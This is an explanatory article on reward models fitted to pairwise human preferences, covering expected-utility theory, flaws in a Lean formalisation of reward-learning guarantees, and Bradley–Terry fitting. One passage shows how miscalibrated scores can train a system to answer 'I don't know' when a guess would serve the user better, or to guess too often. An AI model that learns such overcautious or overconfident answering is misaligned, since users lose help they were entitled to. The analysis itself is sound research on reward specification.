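# Learning utility functions from pairwise preferences: what reward models assume and what can be guaranteed

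## What is a reward model, and what would make it correct?

A reward model is a function that takes a possible output of an AI system and returns a score, a number meant to measure how good that output is. To train it, developers show people many thousands of pairs of outputs and record which output in each pair they prefer. They then adjust the function until the preferred outputs tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

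The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model with a small added final layer that outputs a single number. Last, they have the first model generate answers, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the first model to raise its average score. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, mention applications beyond chatbots, such as controllers for machines, kidney exchange programmes and recommendation systems, and they treat "reward model" and "utility function" as synonyms.

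The term "utility function" comes from decision theory and economics, where it has a strict meaning that a reward model does not automatically satisfy. The people who supplied the data chose one answer over another without saying how much better it was. Training nevertheless treats the model's scores as quantities and averages them. Whether those averages mean anything depends on the people who chose, the pairs they saw and the fitting procedure.

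### Why developers collect comparisons

Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgments and keep ratings, such as a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), mostly as side information. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Users supply comparisons too. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which is better, and the image generator Midjourney returns several pictures per request and learns from the one the user picks.

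The main argument for comparisons is that a rating has no fixed reference point. One person's 4 is another's 3, and the same person's standard may drift over an afternoon. In a pair, each option serves as the reference for the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) likewise credits pairwise judgments of search results with better agreement between assessors.

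*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measures the difference using AI judges instead of people. Two language models judged six candidate replies to each of 300 situations, once by scoring each reply separately and once by comparing it directly with a human's reply. The two judges' assessments correlated at .71 for direct comparisons and .36 for separate scores. Separate scoring needed about seven judgments per reply to reach the same reliability that comparison reached with fewer than two. Judges can agree and still be wrong, however, and the gap in accuracy was much smaller. Comparisons agreed with the majority ranking of human participants 73% of the time, and separate scores did so 63–69% of the time.

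Comparisons also have drawbacks. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that ratings can be cheaper and easier to provide, because a thumbs-up requires the evaluator to look at only one item. Kaufmann and colleagues add that each comparison carries little information, so a reward model can easily learn to reward a feature that just happened to appear in the answers people liked.

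For this question, the most important missing information is how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Someone who finds an answer slightly better and someone who finds it enormously better record the same choice. Some interfaces do ask for strength of preference. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which workers rated each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers then reduced those ratings to a choice of one answer or the other before training the reward model.

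### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

For example, a user asks a question, and one of three things happens. In outcome A, the system gives a correct and complete answer. In outcome B, it responds "I don't know." In outcome C, it gives a wrong answer. The user likes A best and C least.

A preference relation specifies which options a person likes at least as much as which others. If the person likes each of two options at least as much as the other, they are indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on this relation. Completeness means the person can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then they like A at least as much as C. When the number of options is finite, a utility function exists if and only if both conditions hold. A utility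 function assigns a number u(X) to each option X so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when the person likes X at least as much as Y.

Many assignments of numbers fit the same preferences. For the user in the example, (3, 1, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (100, 99, 0) all fit the preferences among A, B and C. Numbers that represent only the order of preference are called ordinal utilities.

Order stops being enough once chance comes in. A lottery, or gamble, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is the special case in which one outcome has probability 1. The expected utility of a lottery L that yields outcome i with probability pᵢ is the probability-weighted average

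$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(i),$$

and the expected-utility ordering ranks lotteries by this number. Let the user's true utilities be 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A coin flip between A and C is then worth ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5. A sure B is worth 1. So this user would rather have the system guess, at even odds of being right, than have it admit ignorance. (That a person ranks lotteries by any such average is itself an assumption. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which it holds.)

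Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. An even gamble over outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and one over outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. But if only the order of the outcomes matters, we can relabel the 5 as a 10 without any change in the person's preferences over outcomes. The second gamble then averages 5 and ranks higher.

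Ranking lotteries requires cardinal utilities, which fix the ratios of the differences between outcomes as well as their order. In the running example, B lies one third of the way up from C to A because the user is indifferent between a sure B and a lottery that gives A with probability ⅓ and C otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is ⅓ · 3 = 1, the same as B's. The origin and unit remain arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility and adding 1 gives 7, 3 and 1, which rank every lottery the same way.

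People also make errors when they choose. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose consistently only about 75–85% of the time. Their model therefore separates an option's expected utility, which represents the person's underlying preference, from a random response error added when the person chooses. The "true utilities" 3, 1, 0 describe the underlying preference. A reward model is correct to the extent that it captures that preference, regardless of errors in the person's choices.

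### Four standards of correctness

Suppose developers have fitted scores to a collection of comparisons among A, B and C. Calling the scores correct could mean at least four things, each stricter than the last.

The weakest standard is predictive accuracy on new comparisons drawn from the same source as the training pairs. Ge and colleagues define the error as the probability that the fitted scores and the true utilities disagree about which option in such a pair is better. Reproducing a person's mistake therefore counts as an error. Because the measure is an average over pairs, rare pairs hardly affect it. If the true utilities rank A above B above C, and only one pair in a hundred compares B with C, then scores of 3, 0 and 1 for A, B and C are right on 99% of pairs, even though they rank a wrong answer (C) above "I don't know" (B).

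A stricter standard requires the scores to rank all sure outcomes correctly, however rarely a pair comes up. Any three descending scores, such as 3, 2, 0, meet this standard, but 3, 0, 1 do not.

An even stricter requirement is that the scores put all lotteries in the right order, and 3, 2, 0 fails it. Under these scores the coin flip between A and C still averages 1.5, but a sure B now scores 2, so B ranks higher even though the user prefers the coin flip. More generally, a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C averages 3p under both the true utilities and the fitted scores. It beats B under the true utilities whenever p is above 1/3, but under the fitted scores only when p is above 2/3, so the fitted scores wrongly rank B above every such lottery with p between 1/3 and 2/3.

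Error-free comparisons between sure outcomes, however many are collected, cannot show that a reward model has the sizes of utility differences wrong. Suppose one user assigns outcomes A, B and C utilities of 3, 1 and 0, and another assigns them 3, 2 and 0. If neither makes mistakes, they give the same answer every time they are asked which of two outcomes they prefer. The usual fitting procedure infers the sizes of these differences only from how often people contradict themselves.

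The last standard is that the scores recover the utility values, up to origin and unit. Recovering them exactly is no stricter a requirement than ordering every lottery correctly. The user is indifferent between B and the one-in-three chance of A, so scores that order all lotteries correctly must satisfy r(B) = ⅓ r(A) + ⅔ r(C), where r is the score. This equation determines where B's score lies between the other two. The same argument works for any number of outcomes, so cardinal utilities are unique once the origin and unit are fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia states.

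The two standards stop being equivalent when they are met only approximately, which is the best that finite data allow. Accurate values still guarantee that any ranking errors are small. If, with origin and unit fixed, every score lies within some small ε of the true utility, then the average score of any lottery also lies within ε of its expected utility. The scores can therefore reverse two lotteries only if their expected utilities differ by at most 2ε. For example, if B's score is 1.1 instead of 1, the scores misrank B only against A-or-C gambles with a chance of A between 33.3% and 36.7%, and the user is nearly indifferent between those gambles and B.

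A reward model may correctly predict choices between a few lotteries even when its values are far off. Suppose a person prefers a coin flip between A and C to getting B for certain. If the model scores A at 3 and C at 0, any score for B between 0 and 1.5 predicts that preference correctly. Ge and colleagues therefore measure how well a model recovers values separately from how well it predicts choices. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and measure the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

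### Why training depends on the order of lotteries

Knowing the order of sure outcomes might seem enough for a developer, because a language model gives one answer at a time and each answer is a definite piece of text.

But what the developers train is not an answer. It is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output, and a policy is therefore a lottery over outputs. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the score of that answer. In the simplest version that Lambert sets out, training looks for the policy with the highest average score, which for a given prompt is

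$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

This is the expected-utility formula with the reward model's score in place of the utility. Whenever training changes the policy's probabilities because the change raises the average score, it relies on the scores to rank two lotteries.

The spacing between scores would not matter if the system could produce outcome A at will. The best policy would then always produce A, and any scores with A on top would lead to that policy, so 3, 2, 0 would serve as well as 3, 1, 0. In practice the system often cannot do this, because it does not always know which answer is correct. On a hard question it chooses between a sure B and some gamble between A and C, and the spacing affects that choice. Developers also usually add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with, as Lambert describes, and this tends to keep the probability spread over several answers.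 Kaufmann and colleagues warn more generally that developers fit the reward to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, which may produce a worse policy than the true reward would have.

Suppose that, in the running example, the system's best guess on a certain kind of question is right half the time. Guessing is then worth 1.5 to the user on average, and saying "I don't know" is worth 1. If the reward model gives 3 to a right answer, 2 to "I don't know" and 0 to a wrong answer, guessing averages 1.5 and "I don't know" gets 2. Training therefore pushes the system towards "I don't know", and the user loses an average of half a unit of utility on each such question.

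Wrong scores can also make the system guess too often. Scores of 3 for a correct answer, 0.2 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer also rank the three sure outcomes correctly. Under these scores, a guess beats "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right is above 1 in 15, but the user wants a guess only when that chance is above 1 in 3. On questions where the chance is 1 in 10, training on these scores would reward the system for guessing, and the user would get an expected utility of 0.3 instead of the 1 they would get from "I don't know".

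## When can preferences be written as expected utility?

The user in the running example has utilities of 3, 1 and 0 for A (a correct answer), B ("I don't know") and C (a wrong answer), but nobody can observe a person's utilities directly. At most, an observer can see which of any two lotteries the person prefers. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if the preferences satisfy four conditions, each outcome can be given a utility so that ranking lotteries by their average utility reproduces every preference. The preferences determine these utilities up to the choice of origin and unit.

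Write p ≽ q if the person likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q, p ≻ q if they like p strictly more, and p ∼ q if they are indifferent. A lottery can have other lotteries as its prizes: αp + (1 − α)r gives p with probability α and r otherwise. The theorem treats such a two-stage lottery as identical to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. For a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation over lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u such that

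$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_i p_i\, u(i) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\, u(i).$$

### The four axioms

Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as for sure outcomes, but they now apply to lotteries. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the user either prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, the user must be able to compare "I don't know" with a guess that has a 40% chance of being right. Improving one option slightly can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. If the user is indifferent between "I don't know" and some guess, they will prefer a guess with a slightly better chance of being right. A user who cannot compare the two will still be unable to after the chance rises by a percentage point or two.

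Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If the user likes B at least as much as a 30% guess, and a 30% guess at least as much as a 20% guess, then they like B at least as much as a 20% guess.

Continuity requires that, whenever p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r with a probability of p below 1 is better than q, and some other mixture with a probability of p above 0 is worse than q. For the user, this means that a guess with a high enough chance of being right must be better than "I don't know", and a guess with a high enough chance of being wrong must be worse. Suppose the question is about the dose of a dangerous medicine, and the user would refuse any chance of a wrong answer if they could have "I don't know" instead. This user violates continuity. No utility for a wrong answer can represent the refusal, because whatever finite number we choose, a guess with a high enough chance of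 being right will have a higher expected utility than "I don't know".

Independence requires that p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1. Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* states the axiom in this form for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For example, suppose a user prefers a guess with even odds of A or C to a sure B, and a fault then turns half of all responses into wrong answers under either policy. Guessing now gives A 25% of the time and C 75% of the time, while the other policy gives B and C half the time each. Independence requires the user to still prefer guessing, because the fault affects both options in the same way. This is a strong requirement, and many people violate it in some experiments.

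### Measuring a utility by indifference

The proof that these utilities exist also gives a method for measuring them. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst. If the person is indifferent between A and C, they are indifferent between all lotteries, and every outcome can have utility 0. Otherwise, let a "p guess" be a lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.

A guess with a higher chance of A is always better. For example, a 60% guess is better than a 30% guess. By independence, the 60% guess is better than a sure C, because it differs only in replacing C with A 60% of the time. The 30% guess is the same lottery as a coin flip between the 60% guess and a sure C. Choosing it over the 60% guess therefore means getting a sure C instead of the 60% guess half of the time, which is worse by independence. The same argument works for any two chances.

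Now take an outcome B strictly between A and C. By continuity, some guesses beat B and some lose to it. Let p\* be the greatest lower bound of the chances at which a guess beats B. There are three possibilities for the p\* guess itself:

- If it beat B, continuity (applied to the p\* guess, B and C) would give a slightly lower chance at which a guess still beats B. Then p\* would not be a lower bound.
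- If it lost to B, continuity (applied to A, B and the p\* guess) would give a slightly higher chance at which a guess still loses. All lower chances would lose as well, so p\* would not be the greatest lower bound.
- By completeness, the only remaining possibility is that the person is indifferent between the p\* guess and B.

No other chance has this property. If the person were indifferent between B and each of two gambles with different chances of A, then by transitivity the two gambles would be equally good, but the one with the higher chance of A is better.

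The utility of B is this indifference chance, p\*, on a scale where A has utility 1 and C has utility 0. Any outcome tied with A also has utility 1, and any outcome tied with C has utility 0. For the user in the running example, the indifference chance is 1/3. An interviewer could narrow it down by asking the user to choose between a sure B and guesses with different chances of A. The user would choose the guess over B at a 50% chance of A, reject it at 25%, and choose it at 37.5%, so after three questions the utility of B must lie between 0.25 and 0.375.

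It remains to show that averages of these numbers rank all lotteries correctly. Take a lottery that gives A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.2. Since the user is indifferent between B and a 1/3 guess, independence lets us put the guess in place of B without making the lottery better or worse. The result contains only A and C, and the chance of A is

$$0.2 + 0.6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.4.$$

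So the user finds this lottery exactly as good as a 40% guess. We can replace a lottery with any number of outcomes in the same way, by an equally good guess whose chance of A is Σ pᵢ u(i), the lottery's expected utility. Because the user prefers a higher chance of A, they prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

Conversely, if somebody ranks lotteries by expected utility, their preferences satisfy all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are real numbers. Continuity holds because the expected utility of a mixture changes continuously with the mixing probability. Independence holds because the expected utility of αp + (1 − α)r is α EU(p) + (1 − α) EU(r). Replacing p with q leaves the second term unchanged, so r does not affect which mixture is preferred.

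### What the numbers mean

The method gave A, B and C utilities of 1, 1/3 and 0, while the running example uses 3, 1 and 0. These are the same utilities in different units. Suppose u and v both represent a person's preferences over lotteries, and the person is not indifferent between A and C. Let X be any outcome, with indifference chance p. Since u and v must both give X the same value as a p guess,

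$$u(X) = u(C) + p\,[u(A) - u(C)], \qquad v(X) = v(C) + p\,[v(A) - v(C)].$$

Solving the first equation for p and putting the result into the second gives v(X) = a·u(X) + b, where

$$a = \frac{v(A) - v(C)}{u(A) - u(C)} > 0, \qquad b = v(C) - a\,u(C).$$

The constants a and b do not depend on X, so v is a positive rescaling of u plus a shift. Conversely, any such transformation of u leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, because it rescales and shifts every expected utility in the same way.

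This settles which statements about utility have a meaning. "A is three times as good as B" has none: the ratio of the two numbers is 3 on the scale 3, 1, 0, but 7/3 on the equivalent scale 7, 3, 1. "The step from B up to A is twice the step from C up to B" does have one, because it holds on both scales. It describes the odds the user will accept. The user is indifferent between B and a guess exactly when the odds of being right are 1 to 2, and those odds equal the smaller step divided by the larger,

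$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{u(B) - u(C)}{u(A) - u(B)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The utilities in the theorem summarise a person's preferences. The theorem does not assume that people consult numbers in their heads. Because the utilities only summarise preferences, they do not separate how much a person likes B from how much that person dislikes taking risks. A user who finds "I don't know" rather useless but hates gambling may have the same indifference chance as a user who finds it quite helpful and is relaxed about gambling. A developer who wants to predict choices between lotteries does not need to tell these users apart, but somebody who reads the utilities as amounts of satisfaction would need to.

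If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees that a correct reward function exists and is unique apart from its origin and unit. It does not guarantee that any particular procedure will find that function. The proof uses the person's preferences over infinitely many lotteries, including the exact chance at which they switch from one option to another. A developer training a reward model has only a finite list of choices, most of them between two definite answers.

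### A computer-checked version of the theorem

In 2025, Jingyuan Li formalised the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Li also tried to connect the theorem to reward learning, in a section called "Reward Learning with Provable Guarantees".

A proof assistant checks that conclusions follow from assumptions, but it does not check that the assumptions are the intended ones. In Li's version of the axioms, independence is as intended but continuity is not. Li splits independence into one condition for strict preference and one for indifference, and shows that together they are equivalent to the usual axiom. The usual continuity axiom starts from three lotteries in strict order, p ≻ q ≻ r. Li requires only p ≽ q ≽ r with p ≻ r, which allows q to be the same lottery as p. Suppose the user prefers A to C, and let p and q both be a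 sure A and r be a sure C. Li's continuity axiom then requires the user to strictly prefer some lottery between A and C, with less than a 100% chance of A, to a sure A. This contradicts independence, which makes every such lottery worse than a sure A.

The two axioms therefore contradict each other whenever a person strictly prefers one lottery to another. Only someone who is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies every axiom, and the theorem is trivial for that person because any constant utility function will do. The user with utilities 3, 1 and 0 violates Li's continuity axiom. Li says that using strict inequalities adds precision by avoiding boundary cases, but the axiom fails in those cases. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r and handling ties separately fixes the problem. The classical theorem is unaffected.

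*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists this mistake, "contradictory premises", among the errors people make when they translate mathematics into Lean. Its example is a strictly increasing sequence whose last term equals its first. One protection is to build an example that satisfies the assumptions. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) does this for a set of economic axioms by constructing a small model with Robinson Crusoe in it, which would be impossible if the axioms were inconsistent. But a trivial example can miss the problem. Li's paper includes a placeholder set of preferences in which every lottery is at least as good as every other. This is complete indifference, which satisfies the assumptions. Trying to construct the user from the running example would have exposed the problem.

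### "Reward Learning with Provable Guarantees"

The definitions in Li's section on reward learning are short. A reward model consists of a utility for each outcome and a preference relation over lotteries, which by default ranks lotteries by expected utility. A dataset is a list of pairs of lotteries, with the preferred lottery first. Three conditions link them:

- Coverage: the dataset contains at least one pair.
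- Consistency: no pair appears in both orders.
- Fit: for every pair in the dataset, the model ranks the first lottery at least as high as the second.

The key statement is that if all three conditions hold, the model's preferences are complete and transitive.

The conditions do not closely match their names. A single comparison between A and C counts as coverage, although it gives no information about B, and Li labels this definition a simplification. A comment in the code describes consistency as the absence of cycles, but a dataset with A over B, B over C and C over A passes. The consistency condition is also too strict, because it rules out any dataset that contains a pair in both orders. Chen and Liu's evidence on repeated choices suggests that people do not always give the same answer twice, so any large dataset with repeated questions will soon contain such a pair. A model that gives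 every outcome a score of 0 meets the fit condition on every possible dataset, because it ranks every lottery at least as high as every other.

None of this affects the conclusion, which does not depend on the conditions. Any model that ranks lotteries by expected utility has a complete and transitive ranking, whatever its utilities are and wherever they came from. The ranking is complete because the expected utilities of any two lotteries are real numbers, so one is at least as large as the other. It is transitive because if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) and EU(q) ≥ EU(r), then EU(p) ≥ EU(r). This holds for a model fitted to a million careful comparisons, for one with random scores, and for one that gives C a score of 3, B a score of 1 and A a score of 0, and so ranks wrong answers above right ones.

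A person's preferences may be incomplete or intransitive, so both properties are worth checking. A reward model's rankings are always complete and transitive, because the model assigns each output a number and ranks outputs by those numbers. The coherence of its rankings is therefore no evidence that they match the person's.

Li does not prove even this easy statement. In the Lean code it is an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In the main text, Li describes the coherence of learned reward models as proved, but acknowledges in an appendix that the key statement is an assumption. Lean's developers warn in the language reference that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine the foundations of proofs. For that reason, Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses.

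This particular axiom is false as written, because the preference relation in a reward model is only a default. In Lean, somebody who builds an object of this type may replace a default value with another value of the same type, and nothing in Li's definition forces the preference relation to agree with the utilities. A contradiction takes only a few steps:

1. Let the dataset contain one pair, a sure A preferred to a sure C. It is non-empty, and the reverse pair does not appear, so it satisfies coverage and consistency.
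2. Build a reward model with any utilities, and replace its default preference relation with one that ranks a sure A at least as high as a sure C and makes no other comparison at all.
3. This model fits the dataset, since it agrees with the only recorded pair.
4. By Li's axiom, the model's preferences are complete. Completeness, applied to a sure B and itself, means that the model ranks B at least as high as B.
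5. By construction the model makes no such comparison, which is a contradiction.

Any statement can be proved in Lean from a contradiction, including both that a given reward model matches the person perfectly and that it does not. This affects only proofs that use the axiom, and Li's proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not use it. Defining the preference relation from the utilities fixes the problem, because nobody can then substitute a different relation. The axiom becomes a theorem with a proof of two or three lines, and the three conditions on the dataset become unnecessary.

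None of these definitions includes the person whose preferences the model should capture. An earlier part of the paper, on aligned AI systems, does include a relation for human preferences and a principle of deference to them. As Li explains the principle, the AI should prefer p to q if people prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r. The printed code swaps p and q in the condition. Suppose people like A more than C. Everything they like less than C, they also like less than A, so the printed condition holds with C as p and A as q, and the AI must rank C at least as high as A. The safety condition beside it requires that, for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is another that the AI ranks at least as high, but nothing prevents the two from being the same lottery.

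Li's later work in Lean, *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026), deals with a different theorem and does not revise the section on reward learning, but it treats assumptions much more carefully. It states each unproved step as a named condition in the theorem that needs it. Lean's printout of the axioms behind each main theorem lists only the three that are standard in Lean. The same check would flag the reward-learning axiom of 2025.

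It would not flag the faulty continuity condition, because that condition is part of the definition of a preference relation and not a separate axiom. Li and colleagues point out that a theorem can have assumptions even when the report is clean. They describe discovering that one of their own conditions was too strong by trying it on a simple model, and then correcting it.

### What a useful guarantee would mention

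A guarantee about a reward model has to compare the model with something outside it. Write u for the person's true utility function and r̂ for the reward model that a procedure produces from n comparisons. A typical guarantee then has the form

$$\Pr\big[\,\mathrm{error}(\hat r, u) \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ \ge\ 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability covers the luck of which comparisons the developers happened to collect and which mistakes people made in answering them. The error might be the share of new pairs that r̂ misranks, or its largest gap from u on a common scale.

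The utility function u represents the person's true preferences. Without it, we can prove at most that the model is coherent, and a model that prefers wrong answers can also be coherent.

What can be guaranteed depends on the number of comparisons, n, and on how developers choose the pairs. A million comparisons between A and C, all in favour of A, do not constrain the score of B. A useful coverage condition would rule out such a dataset and constrain how often B appears and what it is compared with. A useful condition on the answers would allow for people who sometimes contradict themselves, and specify how often or in what way they do so.

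The error size ε is necessary because no finite number of choices can determine a quantity such as 1/3 exactly. In the interview about B, three error-free answers placed its utility between 0.25 and 0.375. Any estimate in that range is less than 0.125 from B's true utility, so a developer who uses it can misrank B only against guesses whose chance of being right is within 12.5 percentage points of 1/3. This guarantee is small, but it concerns the user's own preferences and improves with each further answer. Learning theorists have proved similar guarantees for much larger sets of options, in some cases without assuming any particular model of how people make mistakes.

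## How is a reward model fitted to comparisons?

Developers nearly always assume a particular model of how people make mistakes, because mistakes let them estimate from choices how far apart outcomes are in utility. Suppose the user in the running example compares each pair of outcomes 100 times, choosing A (a correct answer) over B ("I don't know") 73 times, B over C (a wrong answer) 88 times, and A over C 95 times. The 27 choices of B over A suggest that A and B are fairly close in utility, and the 5 choices of C over A suggest that A and C are far apart. To quantify these differences, developers need a formula that links a difference in utility to how often people choose the outcome with lower utility.

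### Utility plus noise

The usual formulas come from random utility models, which add random noise to each option's utility and assume that the person picks whichever total is higher. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described such a model in 1927 for judgments of things like handwriting samples. An observer who sees the same two samples again often gives a different answer, so Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next. In the simplest of his five versions, each impression follows a normal distribution around the option's scale value, with the same standard deviation s for every option, and the impressions vary independently. The probability of choosing option i over option j is then

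$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone considered equal spreads acceptable for rough measurement. His full version gives each option its own spread and lets the two impressions be correlated.

Thurstone defined his scale of excellence as the spacing that makes impressions normally distributed. He did not claim to have found that they were normally distributed on an existing scale. A distance on his scale therefore reflects how often an observer confuses two options, and interpreting it as a difference in utility requires a further assumption.

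The Bradley–Terry model, now the standard choice for reward models, uses a different noise distribution. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of it. One assumes Gumbel noise, which follows a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. An impression that averages many small stimuli is approximately normally distributed, while one that equals the strongest of them approximately follows a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus.

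With Gumbel noise of scale s, the probability that the impression of option i is at most t is

$$F_i(t) = \exp\!\left(-\pi_i e^{-t/s}\right), \qquad \pi_i = e^{u_i/s}.$$

Option i wins if its impression lands at some value t and the impression of j lands below t. Adding up over all values of t gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \int F_j(t)\,F_i'(t)\,dt = \int \frac{\pi_i}{s}\, e^{-t/s} \exp\!\left(-(\pi_i+\pi_j)e^{-t/s}\right)dt.$$

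The integrand is πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) times the derivative of exp(−(πᵢ + πⱼ)e^(−t/s)), and that function rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The integral is therefore

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) of choosing i over j equals the utility difference divided by the noise scale. In the example, the odds of choosing A over B are 73 to 27, so the log-odds are 0.99. The log-odds are 1.99 for B over C and 2.94 for A over C.

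The link function turns a utility difference into a choice probability. It is Φ in Thurstone's model and σ in Bradley–Terry, and the two usually give similar fits. Under Thurstone's model, the same choice rates give distances of 0.87, 1.66 and 2.33 in units of s, so in both models the step from C up to B is about twice the step from B up to A.

### Finding the scores

Let r be the score that the developers want to fit, and let w_ij be the number of times people chose i over j. Maximum-likelihood fitting picks the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. If the choices are independent, it maximises

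$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Machine-learning papers usually minimise the negative of this sum, the Bradley–Terry loss. The derivative with respect to one option's score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = \sum_j \Big[\, w_{ij} - (w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) \Big],$$

which is the number of comparisons that option i won minus the number it should have won according to the current scores. If all scores start at 0, the model predicts 100 wins for each outcome. In fact A won 168, B won 115 and C won 17, so A's score should rise, B's should rise a little and C's should fall. The fit is finished when predicted and actual wins agree for every option.

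When there are few enough options to give each its own entry in a table, simple repeated updates find the answer. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, replaces each π in turn by

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)},$$

a rule that is in some cases over a hundred times faster than Zermelo's original one. Starting from π = 1 for all three outcomes and setting C's score to 0, one round gives scores of 2.56, 2.23 and 0. A second gives 3.01, 1.96 and 0, and the updates settle at 2.97, 1.98 and 0.

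So the fitted scores are about 3, 2 and 0, while the user's true utilities are 3, 1 and 0. A person with those true utilities can choose at exactly these rates, and the next section explains why. The difference is not due to an arithmetic error or a small sample.

A table cannot score an answer that nobody has compared. A linear model can, because it computes the score from features of the answer, such as its length or its number of factual errors: r(y) = w · φ(y), where φ(y) lists the features and w their weights. Its gradient is

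$$\sum_k \big[1 - \sigma(r(y_k^+) - r(y_k^-))\big]\,\big(\phi(y_k^+) - \phi(y_k^-)\big),$$

where y⁺ is the winner of comparison k and y⁻ the loser. Each comparison pulls the weights towards the features that the winner had and the loser lacked. The pull is strong if the current model gave the winner a low chance, and almost zero if it was already confident in the winner. The method works only if somebody has chosen features that can express what people care about.

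A neural network learns its own features. The formula stays the same, except that the gradients of the two scores with respect to the network's parameters replace φ(y⁺) and φ(y⁻). For a table or a linear model, the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network. A neural network can also memorise its training pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues list common remedies, including a penalty on large parameters and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

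### What the choices leave open

The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. For a chatbot, people compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a score of 4 on another. This does no harm when training raises the average score, because adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers the policy should favour.

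The data also cannot separate the unit of utility from the noise scale. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 with s = 1 give the same choice rates as utilities of 30, 20 and 0 with s = 10. What the fit estimates, if the model is right, is

$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{s} + c.$$

Thurstone set the origin and unit of his scale by convention, using one specimen as the origin and its spread as the unit. Kaufmann and colleagues report that estimating how precise a person's choices are requires a calibration reward, meaning some options whose true reward is already known. The missing unit doesn't change how one person's gambles are ranked. It does affect how strongly the scores weigh against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it is an obstacle when developers pool choices from several people whose noise differs.

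### When there is no best fit

Suppose the user chooses A over C in all 100 comparisons. Raising A's score relative to C's always makes these choices more probable under the model. A gap of 5 gives each choice a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so no finite gap fits the data best. Newman shows that any option that wins all its comparisons has an infinite fitted score.

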